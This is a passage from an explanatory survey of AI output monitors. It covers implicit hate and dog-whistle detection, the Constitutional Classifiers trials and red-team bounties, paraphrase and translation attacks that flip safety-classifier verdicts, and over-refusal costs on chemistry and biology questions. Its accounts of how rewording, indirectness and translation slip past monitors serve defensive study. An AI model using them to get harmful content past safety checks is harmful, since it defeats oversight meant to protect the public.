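At least two of the three workers agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but three people choosing at random among three labels would do so 78% of the time. All three agreed on only 45.6%. When asked what kind of implicit hate a tweet expressed, such as irony or a threat, crowd workers agreed less than 30% of the time, so ElSherief and colleagues trained three research assistants instead. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.61 in one check and 0.55 in a later one.

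The best classifier of the time, based on BERT, reached an F1 of 70.4% at separating implicit hate from other tweets. Many of the tweets it missed used a coded symbol or conveyed hate by combining two harmless statements, as in "I like him and he's white". It also flagged harmless tweets because they contained words such as "Jew" or "Black".

Language models still depend too much on individual words. Ye, Song and colleagues found that they are worse at classifying hate speech without swearing and harmless text with swearing, and that adding or hiding swear words can reverse their classifications. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard classifiers did worse on ToxiGen, a 2022 collection of machine-written implicit hate, than on explicit hate. The paper also cites evidence that GPT-4o often misinterprets hateful metaphors.

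### Dog whistles

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but has a second, often hateful meaning for insiders. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as effeminate. Checking text against a list of such words cannot distinguish the two uses.

Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, built a collection of 16,550 coded uses as follows:

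1. They took about 340 dog whistles from the glossary in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* and searched Reddit and US congressional records for them. This produced about seven million passages, many of them innocent.
2. They sampled 100,000 passages and gave GPT-4 the coded meaning of a word together with a set of sentences that contained it. GPT-4 picked out the coded uses.
3. They repeated this three times and kept only the sentences on which GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

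On a small hand-labelled set, 95.7% of the sentences GPT-4 selected this way were coded. When the researchers checked 400 examples from the finished collection, the figure was 85.3%, or 89.4% if they counted coded meanings that the glossary did not list. New meanings will keep appearing, so a fixed glossary goes out of date. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) introduces a benchmark for finding new dog whistles automatically.

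Detecting a dog whistle without being told which word to look for is harder. On 100 test sentences, half of them coded, crowd workers answered correctly 66.8% of the time and GPT-4 85%. Gemini reached 86.7% after seeing some examples, but it gave the right definition for only 73.5%. All these scores are probably inflated, because Kruk and colleagues kept only sentences on which their two annotators agreed. In a related test, Gemini's safety filter blocked some answers and Mixtral refused to give others, so an operator should check that an LLM judge will return a verdict on the material it has to judge.

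*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on coded language in Chinese online reviews. No model was best on every measure, as Gemini had the highest recall, DeepSeek the best F1 and a small Qwen model the highest precision.

### Sensitive information that is implied

Text can also imply private facts. In *Beyond Refusal*, Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which language models worked out people's location, income or politics from text with the obvious personal details removed. In their own study, they asked thirteen models questions designed to draw out sensitive content and used GPT-5 as a judge to look for it in the answers.

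The judge found sensitive content in 78% of answers on average. Two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, almost completely failed to detect it, with average F1 scores of 0.01 and 0.17. These scores do not measure the detection of hints alone, because the researchers' definition of sensitive content also covers damaging claims about people and false information that endangers the public, which an answer can state openly. A classifier may also pass an answer because its own policy does not forbid that content.

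They then had one model criticise each answer and another rewrite it, for up to three rounds, which reduced the share of sensitive answers to 51%. Most of the improvement came from the instructions for the first draft, which alone reduced the share to 55%.

Step-by-step reasoning increased leaks from 74% to 84% of answers in one unprotected model, Qwen3-8B. Suleymanov and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model connect harmless public facts, a risk similar to the one that worries officials when they classify a compilation. With the rewriting defence in place, reasoning instead reduced leaks from 47% to 42%.

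### What a detector has to know

A monitor can recognise the line about the post from the rock as suspicious only if it has information from outside the line. It needs background knowledge, in this case the plot of the lighthouse story, and context, such as what the user asked for. It also needs an estimate of what the likely readers already know.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, measured the value of such information using slang from two extremist forums, Incels and Stormfront. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when it saw only the word, and 90.3% when it also saw ten posts that used it. But when models had to decide whether a word was insider slang at all, example posts generally raised recall and lowered precision.

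The lighthouse story shows why. Suppose the magazine's contract forbids a chatbot even to allude to the story, although copyright would probably allow it. A monitor with no information about the story will pass "as regular as ever, considering". A monitor with the story in its instructions can identify what "considering" refers to. But because hints leave most of their meaning to be inferred, it can also infer the same meaning from an innocent sentence in a history of the postal service, such as "The keepers' letters came ashore all winter, whatever the weather." Giving the monitor the story therefore works partly like lowering its threshold, since it can increase both correct detections and false alarms.

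A similar effect may explain why GPT-4V's accuracy in the image tests fell from 82.5% to 69% when He and colleagues told it which character to look for. Hoag and colleagues withheld the name from their detector to avoid biasing it.

The user's request can be more useful because it helps a monitor tell the two sentences apart. Suppose one output in a thousand alludes to the story, and the line about the post is five times as likely in an allusion as in ordinary writing. An output containing that line then has a 5 / (5 + 999) chance of being an allusion, or about 0.5%. If the user has asked for "something readers of the Pascoe story will smile at", the starting probability might be one in two, and the same line raises it to 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. If the user is writing about the postal service, the probability would stay close to zero.

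Attaching facts to a text may not help. ElSherief and colleagues gave their classifier information from two public knowledge bases about the people and groups in each tweet, and its F1 fell slightly. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) instead uses a language model to write background notes for each post, so the notes can address the particular remark.

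### Whose recognition counts

A monitor's designer has to decide who must recognise the forbidden content for it to count. A rule based on what an ordinary reader would recognise will permit most dog whistles, because people choose them to get past ordinary readers. A rule against hate speech should therefore consider what insiders would recognise, since they are the intended audience. In the glaze example, the reader who matters is a rival potter. The EU's recognisability test for copyright doesn't settle whose recognition counts.

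Insiders may be hard to recruit or unwilling to answer honestly, so experts often stand in for them. De Kock and colleagues hired sociologists who study the two forums and asked them whether seeing someone use a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think that person belonged to the community. In pilot rounds of 50 words, agreement reached a kappa of 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other. Agreement was lower for the types of implicit hate in *Latent Hatred*, although the tasks differ too much to attribute the difference to the experts alone.

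Experts disagree about whether a dog whistle must be intentional. Kruk and colleagues describe a congresswoman who used "terrorist" in its coded, anti-Muslim sense to criticise that usage. Some scholars would count this as an unintentional dog whistle. Intent is an awkward test for a chatbot's output, so it is probably better to ask how its intended readers would understand it. The policy should still permit quotation and explanation, so that the chatbot can help a teacher or moderator understand a coded phrase.

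### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

Disagreement among annotators also limits how accurate anyone can show a monitor to be. The figures published in *Latent Hatred* imply that two randomly chosen workers gave a tweet the same label only 62% of the time. A typical worker matched the majority label on about 83% of tweets, even though that worker's own vote counted towards the majority.

Suppose each test item is either forbidden or permitted, a share *q* of the labels is correct, and the monitor is right with probability *a*. If their mistakes are independent, the monitor's measured accuracy is

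*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

If 90% of the labels in a hint-detection test are correct, a perfect monitor scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. A monitor can score above 90% only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes, so a very high score on such a test is somewhat suspect.

Testers could remove items that annotators disagree about, but these are often the subtle hints the test is meant to cover. They could also report results for unanimous and disputed items separately, which at least shows where the monitor's errors are.

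If the rule concerns recognition, though, disagreement is not always an error, because some subscribers will connect the post from the rock with the forged letters and others will not. The magazine could show each test line to twenty subscribers who have read the story, without telling them what to look for, and record how many think of the forged letters. A monitor could then estimate that share for new lines, and the magazine could decide what share is large enough for the chatbot to withhold the answer.

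## Trials of safety classifiers on reworded harmful content

Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a chemical weapon is harder than protecting the magazine's one story, because no collection of forbidden recipes could include every one that works. A company can instead use a safety classifier, whose written policy forbids the information in any wording, much as a secrecy guide does. Trials of these classifiers are therefore fairly direct evidence of how well a monitor can follow such a rule.

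### From written rules to training examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built classifiers for Anthropic's Claude from a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. One part lists forbidden content, such as how to acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The other lists permitted content, such as school chemistry and the properties of household products. They turned the rules into a classifier as follows:

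1. A language model that will answer anything writes questions on every topic in both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Further programs vary the questions and answers, for example by paraphrasing and translating them, while trying to keep the meaning.
4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and train a language model to separate forbidden from permitted examples.

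The variation is meant to help the classifiers recognise reworded content. Training a classifier on the same forbidden answer in many wordings and languages, always with the same label, should make it rely less on particular words. Adding more kinds of variation generally made the classifiers more robust, as did using more training data and a larger model.

The permitted list was just as important. Including examples generated from it improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learned where the boundary was and could apply a stricter threshold without blocking harmless text. For much the same reason, classification guides also list elements that are not secret. The permitted list for the chemical-weapons classifier even included phishing scams, because the classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons. An output that passes it may therefore still be harmful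 in other ways.

The classifiers also worked better when Sharma and colleagues started from a model without any safety training. Training a model to be harmless already gives it a standard of harm, which can differ from the written rules. For example, the model may flag any discussion of explosives even though the rules cover only chemical weapons.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

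Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so a monitor that checks only the finished answer acts too late. After every token, Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for five tokens would be 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.40. The system stops at the fourth token, and the lower score at the fifth makes no difference. In effect, the score of an answer at token *t* is the highest one so far:

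max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ).

Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, because the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token in each text. The researchers therefore began by training each token's own score to match the label of the whole text, and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

The researchers also checked whether the classifier stops answers early enough. They took 10,000 answers to test prompts, cut the blocked ones at the point where the system would have stopped them, and had a language model judge the remaining text. In 117 cases (1.17%), the user would already have seen harmful information.

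A good classifier can also fail because of the software around it. In an early trial, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testers should therefore evaluate the complete system as users will see it.

### What the first trials found

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 to get past it. They invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively took part, spending about 4,700 hours in total. The testers had to obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

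To grade answers in any wording, the researchers had one language model list the key points in an unguarded model's answers to each question, and another count how many of those points appeared in the testers' results. This method resembles CopyBench's list of plot events and has a similar weakness. A long answer full of general knowledge could score well without being of much practical use.

No tester submitted a single method that, on all ten questions, drew out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions that testers in a bug bounty on the first system found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The summary gives no details, so it may refer to a different round of testing.

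The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so no company could have used it. The trial is evidence that a very strict monitor is hard to get past, but the same result would be much more useful for a monitor that people would tolerate.

It is also weaker evidence about output monitors than about the whole system. On a sample of the testers' prompts, a classifier on the requests cut the success rate from about 14% to 2%. Adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

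For a second version, the researchers built classifiers that needed less compute, covered only chemical weapons and had a much longer permitted list. They tested these automatically on 5,681 attempts in forms that the training data did not include. The guarded system refused over 95%, compared with 14% for Claude alone. However, the researchers had devised these forms themselves, and had chosen the thresholds to do well on their collection of such attempts, which may have improved the result.

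### The cost to ordinary users

The second version blocked far fewer harmless conversations, but the rate depended heavily on the subject.

| Test material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations | 0.38% more than without them |
| 1,000 chemistry questions from real users | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 1.50% |
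| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

The extra refusals affected about 19 of 5,000 conversations in ordinary traffic, but the rate was nine times as high on chemistry questions. A chemistry student would therefore have a much worse experience than the average user, and a researcher might find the system unusable. Operators should measure false positives separately for users whose work is closest to the forbidden subject.

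Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifiers' limited ability with difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so these errors may become rarer as models improve.

The researchers estimated that the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. They calculated this from list prices and the average length of 1,000 conversations, assuming an efficient setup, rather than measuring it on a running service.

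### Reading the question with the answer

A monitor that checks only the output can miss its meaning. For example, "Yes, and keep it there for forty minutes" reveals nothing by itself, but it confirms the whole secret if the user has just asked whether the workshop fires its glaze at 900 Celsius.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier design had this weakness because one classifier read the request and another read the answer. They replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request first, then keeps checking the answer together with the request as the model writes. This needed no special training because their existing request classifier already worked well on whole exchanges.

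Paid testers found serious ways past the exchange classifier less than half as often per attempt as with the earlier design. But the exchange classifier used 50% more computing power, because a larger model now had to read the answers.

### Running a cheap check first

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so Cunningham and colleagues first screen every exchange with a check that uses less compute than the full classifier. Exchanges flagged as suspicious go to the full classifier instead of being refused, so the first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users. A later section covers how errors combine when checks run in sequence.

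In the final system, the low-compute check is a linear probe on Claude's internal states. For every token, the probe multiplies the numbers in those states by fixed weights and adds up the results, which takes almost no extra computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on one 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

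The probe has to cope with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Suppose two answers share an introduction about the history of glazes, but only one goes on to reveal the firing schedule. If training counted every token equally, the probe would learn to treat the introduction as half suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave position *t* the weight

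*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ₛ),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum runs over every scored position *s*. A positive score means harmful and a negative one means harmless. If a text had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, the weights would be about 0.007 and 0.993. The harmless opening would hardly count, so the probe could correctly treat it as harmless.

When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, the system averages its score with the larger classifier's, giving the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. The probe and the classifier ranked test attempts less similarly than two ordinary classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

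| System | Added computing, relative to the earlier design | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of the compute used to run the model. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

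Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But the researchers' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones, so its main advantage is that it uses less compute.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic in which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It includes every exchange the system would have refused, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of those were harmful. At this rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse 500. If only one of those contained weapons information, the precision would be 0.2%, although the refusals would still affect very few users.

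### How far a red-team result extends

In more than 1,700 hours of testing and about 198,000 attempts, people found one serious way past the final system and no universal one. This is encouraging, but there were too few finds to compare it precisely with the earlier design. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four serious finds on average, but if finds occur independently, there would still be about a one in nine chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the rounds.

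The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal method against the version that uses a small classifier and a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that more expert testers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A trial like this can therefore show how a system performs against certain testers, with a certain budget, under one written policy. It can't measure recall on forms of the content that nobody tried. The mathematical limits on filters, covered in a later section, apply however long the testing lasts.

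### Classifiers in everyday use

The written policy strongly affects the number of refusals, as Anthropic's more recent models show. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. The system passed them to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, instead of refusing them outright. This fallback is a useful addition to passing, blocking and escalating, because users whose questions are wrongly flagged still get an answer.

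Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Fewer than 5% therefore had at least one, whatever the reason. This isn't comparable with the 0.05% for the earlier system, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new policy forbade much more.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly go through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, as do some harmless questions close to the boundary, which the company blocks as a safety margin.

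This is a practical advantage of training from written rules. A clearer rule can reduce false alarms without necessarily causing more misses, whereas changing a threshold trades one for the other. But some of the 85% may come from allowing topics that the old rules blocked, rather than better judgement of the same topics. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content but gives no recall figures, so outsiders can't separate the two effects.

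In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it gave the cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin because the model is more capable in that area. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Answers that change label when someone rewords them

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured directly whether six openly available safety classifiers give the same verdict to two wordings of the same answer, which the trials above did not. Each classifier scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1 and labels it safe above 0.5. One gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, probably because it contains the word "unsafe".

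They measure inconsistency by the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. The rate was below 1% for answers that a classifier had confidently called safe, but between 36% and 75%, depending on the classifier, for answers it had confidently called unsafe. Flips from unsafe to safe are the dangerous kind because they let reworded harmful answers through.

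If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of flipping the label, independently of the others, ten paraphrases would produce at least one flip 40% of the time, so these rates do not mean that half of all rewordings escape. The measure is still relevant to a chatbot, because a user can ask for the same answer several times. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some of the unsafe groups were small.

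Some flips may have been correct, because the paraphrase may have changed the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model to check that each paraphrase kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning according to human ratings. A stricter confidence setting raised this to about 92%, but the model then accepted fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. One published example treats "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the first would let authorised people in.

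Their remedy is to train the classifier to give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score. It needs no human labels:

1. Score every paraphrase in the set.
2. Choose one target score for the whole set.
3. Adjust the classifier to reduce the average distance between the paraphrases' scores and the target.

The choice of training target affects both consistency and accuracy. If five wordings of a hateful remark score 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90, where higher means safer, their mean is 0.41, pulled up by the two high scores. Pinneri and Louizos's method instead takes the 25th percentile, here 0.20, because the scores have a long tail towards the safe end. It takes the 75th percentile if the long tail points towards the unsafe end, and the 40th if there is no clear tail. Training towards the mean made the classifiers even more consistent, but largely by making them call more things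 safe, and their accuracy fell.

The table gives the results with the authors' preferred target. The last column comes from a harder test on paraphrases in styles not used in training, such as legal language and pirate talk.

| Classifier | Average flip rate, before and after | Accuracy on a separate benchmark | Flip rate for safe answers in new styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% to 24.7% | 72.5% to 74.5% | 6.5% to 10.0% |
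| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% to 18.2% | 68.7% to 72.0% | 13.3% to 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 27.9% to 9.1% | 80.8% to 82.9% | 18.9% to 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 28.4% to 15.2% | 79.9% to 79.8% | 49.4% to 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% to 15.7% | 47.7% to 49.1% | 9.7% to 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% to 6.5% | 48.0% to 49.1% | 11.5% to 10.2% |

Flip rates fell by 58% on average, a large improvement for a method that uses no human labels. In unseen styles, flips from unsafe to safe also became rarer for all six classifiers, but flips from safe to unsafe became more common for three. Pinneri and Louizos's claim that the training generalises to such styles is therefore only partly right.

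The smaller version of ShieldGemma became very consistent but still labelled fewer than half of the benchmark's answers correctly. Consistency is therefore limited as a goal, because a classifier can give every wording of an answer the same wrong label.

### Bluntness as a false clue

Such flips may occur because classifiers treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this on requests rather than outputs, using 647 harmful requests, each in three versions that differed in how openly they stated the aim. Karne set the thresholds so that each classifier flagged 1% of ordinary requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions but only 15% of the least direct. The rate for the steadiest of the four text classifiers fell from 76% to 59%.

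Karne then shifted one classifier's internal numbers along the direction that usually separates indirect from blunt wording, without changing the text. The share of indirect requests it flagged, among those the protected model had answered, rose from 26% to 100%. Using a direction calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%. This is strong evidence that the classifier was reacting to style, though Karne tested only one classifier this way.

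Combining monitors helped very little. Flagging a request whenever either of two monitors flagged it was never better than using the best single monitor at the same overall false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues had more success combining a probe and a classifier, but they trained both for one narrow policy and tested them on different material. Monitors that work differently don't necessarily make independent mistakes.

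Training on several wordings reduced the problem, but the harmless examples mattered as much as the harmful ones. In the table, recall is measured on indirect requests that the protected model answered.

| Training data | Recall | False alarms on indirect harmless requests | False alarms on harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
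| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

When only the harmful examples included indirect wording, the classifier learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless examples in the same wording corrected this. The last column covers questions such as how to "kill a Python process". Even the best of these versions raised more than ten times as many false alarms on those questions as the original classifier.

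Training data, like Frias's matched test pairs, should include every style under both labels, so that style doesn't predict the label. An operator with a written policy could do this by paraphrasing and translating the permitted examples in the same ways as the forbidden ones.

### Changing only the language of the request

Reading the whole exchange gives a classifier more context, but also more text that can wrongly affect its verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied monitors that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. They translated the user's request into five languages and left everything else, including the action, unchanged, so a consistent monitor should give the same verdict each time.

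Translating or rewording the request barely changed the verdicts of the largest commercial models. Among nine smaller monitors, translation into French changed 1.5% more verdicts than a trivial change of spacing, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4% more. Monitors built for agents were the most sensitive to these changes. Rewording the request in English had less effect than translating it. Larger open models tended to block more harmless actions, while every clear loss of recall was in a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

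One Turkish request raised a monitor's block rate from 12% to 92% of actions. An average over many requests can hide such a failure, so an operator should also check the worst cases in each language its users speak.

The most consistent model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave identical verdicts even when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. Its verdicts apparently did not depend on the request at all, so the request's language did not affect them. That may be fine for judging actions, but a monitor for the glaze secret that ignored the request would miss the reply "Yes, and keep it there for forty minutes".

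### Paraphrases that soften the original

Language models usually write the paraphrases used to train and test monitors on reworded content, and they may remove what the monitor is supposed to detect. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase sentences containing slurs and other offensive expressions, without telling it to tone them down. Ten linguists then labelled a sample of originals and paraphrases as formal or polite, informal, derogatory, or taboo, without knowing which were which.

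Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and about half became informal. The taboo sentences dropped an average of 1.7 levels out of a possible three. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% became informal or polite.

Wrong labels can seriously distort a test. Suppose a test set contains 100 paraphrases of hateful remarks, all labelled forbidden, but 40 of them are no longer hateful. A monitor flags 54 of the 60 that still are, and 2 of the other 40. Its true recall is 90%, but its measured recall is 56%. If the operator trains the monitor on the same set, it will learn from the 40 wrong labels to block acceptable text.

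The effect may be smaller for secret or dangerous information, since a very polite version of the glaze instruction still gives the temperature and the time. Ferrara and colleagues measured how offensive the wording was, not whether the rewording kept the facts. But a model that avoids sensitive subjects might leave out a figure or replace it with something vague, so a test set for information needs a separate check that the facts are still there.

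For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues discarded a reworded question if its answer no longer overlapped enough with the answer to the original. Karne had language models and two people confirm that the rewritten requests kept their intent.

An automatic check alone is risky for offensive language. Six open language models matched the linguists' labels only 35% to 52% of the time, and the best classifier trained on those labels reached 55%. People should therefore relabel at least a sample of the paraphrases without seeing the originals' labels. The operator can then measure recall on the paraphrases that are still forbidden and false positives on the softened ones.

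## What can be proved about similarity and about filters

A trial tests a monitor only on the texts that testers try, whereas a proof could cover every possible text. But a proof needs an exact definition of what is forbidden. Judges have avoided defining copying exactly, though computer scientists have proposed several definitions. Others have proved that some kinds of filter can never be perfect.

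### Copying as a shortcut

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, define the similarity of two works by how much the first helps someone produce the second. A copy needs very little further description for someone who has the original, whereas an independent work needs about as much description with the original as without it.

They measure description by the cost of a computer program:

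cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs).

Let *x* be the original, *y* the suspected copy and *b* the background that anyone may use, such as ideas, facts and stock elements. LK(*y* | *b*) is the lowest cost of any program that outputs *y* when given *b*. The similarity is then

LK(*y* | *b*) − LK(*y* | *b*, *x*).

Running time counts towards the total, with a million steps adding about 20 bits, so a short program gains nothing by trying every possible text until it finds the right one.

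Finding the least complex program for a whole story would take far too long, so Scheffler and colleagues leave the search to the two sides in a lawsuit. The defendant submits a program that produces *y* from the background alone. The plaintiff submits one that also uses *x*. The judge then subtracts the complexity of the plaintiff's program from that of the defendant's.

This toy calculation for the lighthouse story uses invented bit counts and ignores running time. The background includes the premise and the stock elements. The opening adds five details, including the burial in March and the copied misspelling. If each detail is one choice among about 1,000, it takes 10 bits to specify. The wording takes 300 bits in the original, 350 in the paraphrase and 200 in the space-station version. When the story is available, an instruction to copy everything, or to reuse all five details, takes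 10 bits, and pointing to one detail takes 3.

| Version | Cost without the story | Cost with the story | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 50 + 300 = 350 | 10 | 340 |
| Paraphrase | 50 + 350 = 400 | 10 + 350 = 360 | 40 |
| Space station, reusing one detail | 10 + 200 = 210 | 3 + 200 = 203 | 7 |
| Unrelated lighthouse story | 350 | 350 | 0 |

This ranking is much better than the one from token overlap, because the unrelated story now comes last. But the space station's 7 bits depend on treating the imitation of a dead person's habits as a protected detail. If the court treats it as an idea and puts it in the background, the similarity falls to zero. So the court must still do the filtering, the hardest part of Walker's test. Scheffler and colleagues also leave it to the courts to set a cut-off, since the formula has none.

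Mechanical disguises, such as shifting every letter of the story by one place, hardly affect the score, because the plaintiff's program needs only a short extra step to apply the same shift. A monitor has no plaintiff to supply that step, so it would have to detect the disguise itself.

Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that long works cause another difficulty. If both programs are a million bits long, a 1% error in either is 10,000 bits, enough to hide a borrowed scene. They suggest that the plaintiff narrow the claim to the passages that matter.

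### Six cases with the same outcome

Scheffler and colleagues applied their definition to six decided cases and found that it agreed with the court in all six. In *Feist*, 1,309 of the about 47,000 entries in a publisher's telephone directory were identical to entries in a rival's. The names, numbers and alphabetical order were all unprotected, so they were treated as background. Both programs still had to list which entries to include, and the rival's directory gave the plaintiff's program almost no advantage.

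*Morrissey* concerned the rules of a sweepstake, which people can express in only a few ways. If there were eight ways, specifying one would take 3 bits, so even an exact copy would score no more than about 3. The definition reproduces the merger doctrine without a special rule for it.

The other four cases were about bookkeeping forms, part numbers for screws, a jewelled bee and the rewritten program in *Altai*. All six defendants won, so a formula that always gave zero would have matched the courts just as well. For *Altai*, Scheffler and colleagues also started from the court's findings and assumed that the two programs would be about equally complex. The exercise shows that the definition can express the judges' reasoning, but to show that it can detect copying, they would have needed a case such as *Sheldon*, which the playwrights won.

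### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Another approach avoids defining similarity at all. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" model trained without the protected work. A model is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt, no output is more than 2^*k* times as likely as it would be from the safe model. Adding up the outputs that are substantially similar to the work gives

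P(model copies) ≤ 2^*k* × P(safe model copies).

The bound covers paraphrases and borrowed plots as well as exact copies, whichever test of similarity a court uses. How much it helps depends on how likely the safe model is to produce the same thing by chance. Suppose *k* is 10, so the factor is 1,024. If the safe model would write the three opening sentences with probability 2^−100, the real model's probability is at most 2^−90, which is negligible. But if one in a thousand of the safe model's stories has a plot that a court would find too close, the upper limit for the real model is above 100%, so the bound provides no guarantee.

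Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. They split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives every output the smaller of its two probabilities, then scales these up to add to 1. If *d* is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs on a prompt (0 if they are the same, 1 if they never overlap), then for that prompt

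*k* ≤ −log₂(1 − *d*).

At *d* = 0.5, *k* is at most 1, so the risk can at most double, but at *d* = 0.999 it could rise a thousandfold. The bound is therefore weakest when one model has memorised a text and the other has never seen it.

Even the safe model will copy a story if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Vyas and colleagues accept this, comparing it to pasting a text into a word processor. They also say that their method cannot rule out infringement in every setting.

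### Copying by a near access-free model

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proved that models can satisfy the definition and still reproduce their training data word for word.

The construction with two halves can provably return a whole book when the prompt gives only the book's unprotected ideas. This happens for some ways of training the underlying models, provided no other work in the training data has the same ideas. This result does not contradict the theorem, because *k* can vary with the prompt and is too large to be useful for this one.

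The other proof covers models with a small, fixed *k* for every prompt. Each answer may still carry up to *k* bits of information about the training data, and the definition does not limit the number of questions, so a user who asks enough of them can recover everything.

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if someone who knows nothing of a work's wording can get the resulting model to reproduce it. Both proofs use specially built models, so they show a gap in the definition of near access-freeness rather than a fault in ordinary models. Cohen accepts that the definition may be useful in practice.

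Another objection, which Cohen attributes to Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that a copier cannot legally defend itself by showing that it would otherwise have copied the same work from somewhere else. A safe model might copy the work from another source if its training data included a pirated copy or a close adaptation.

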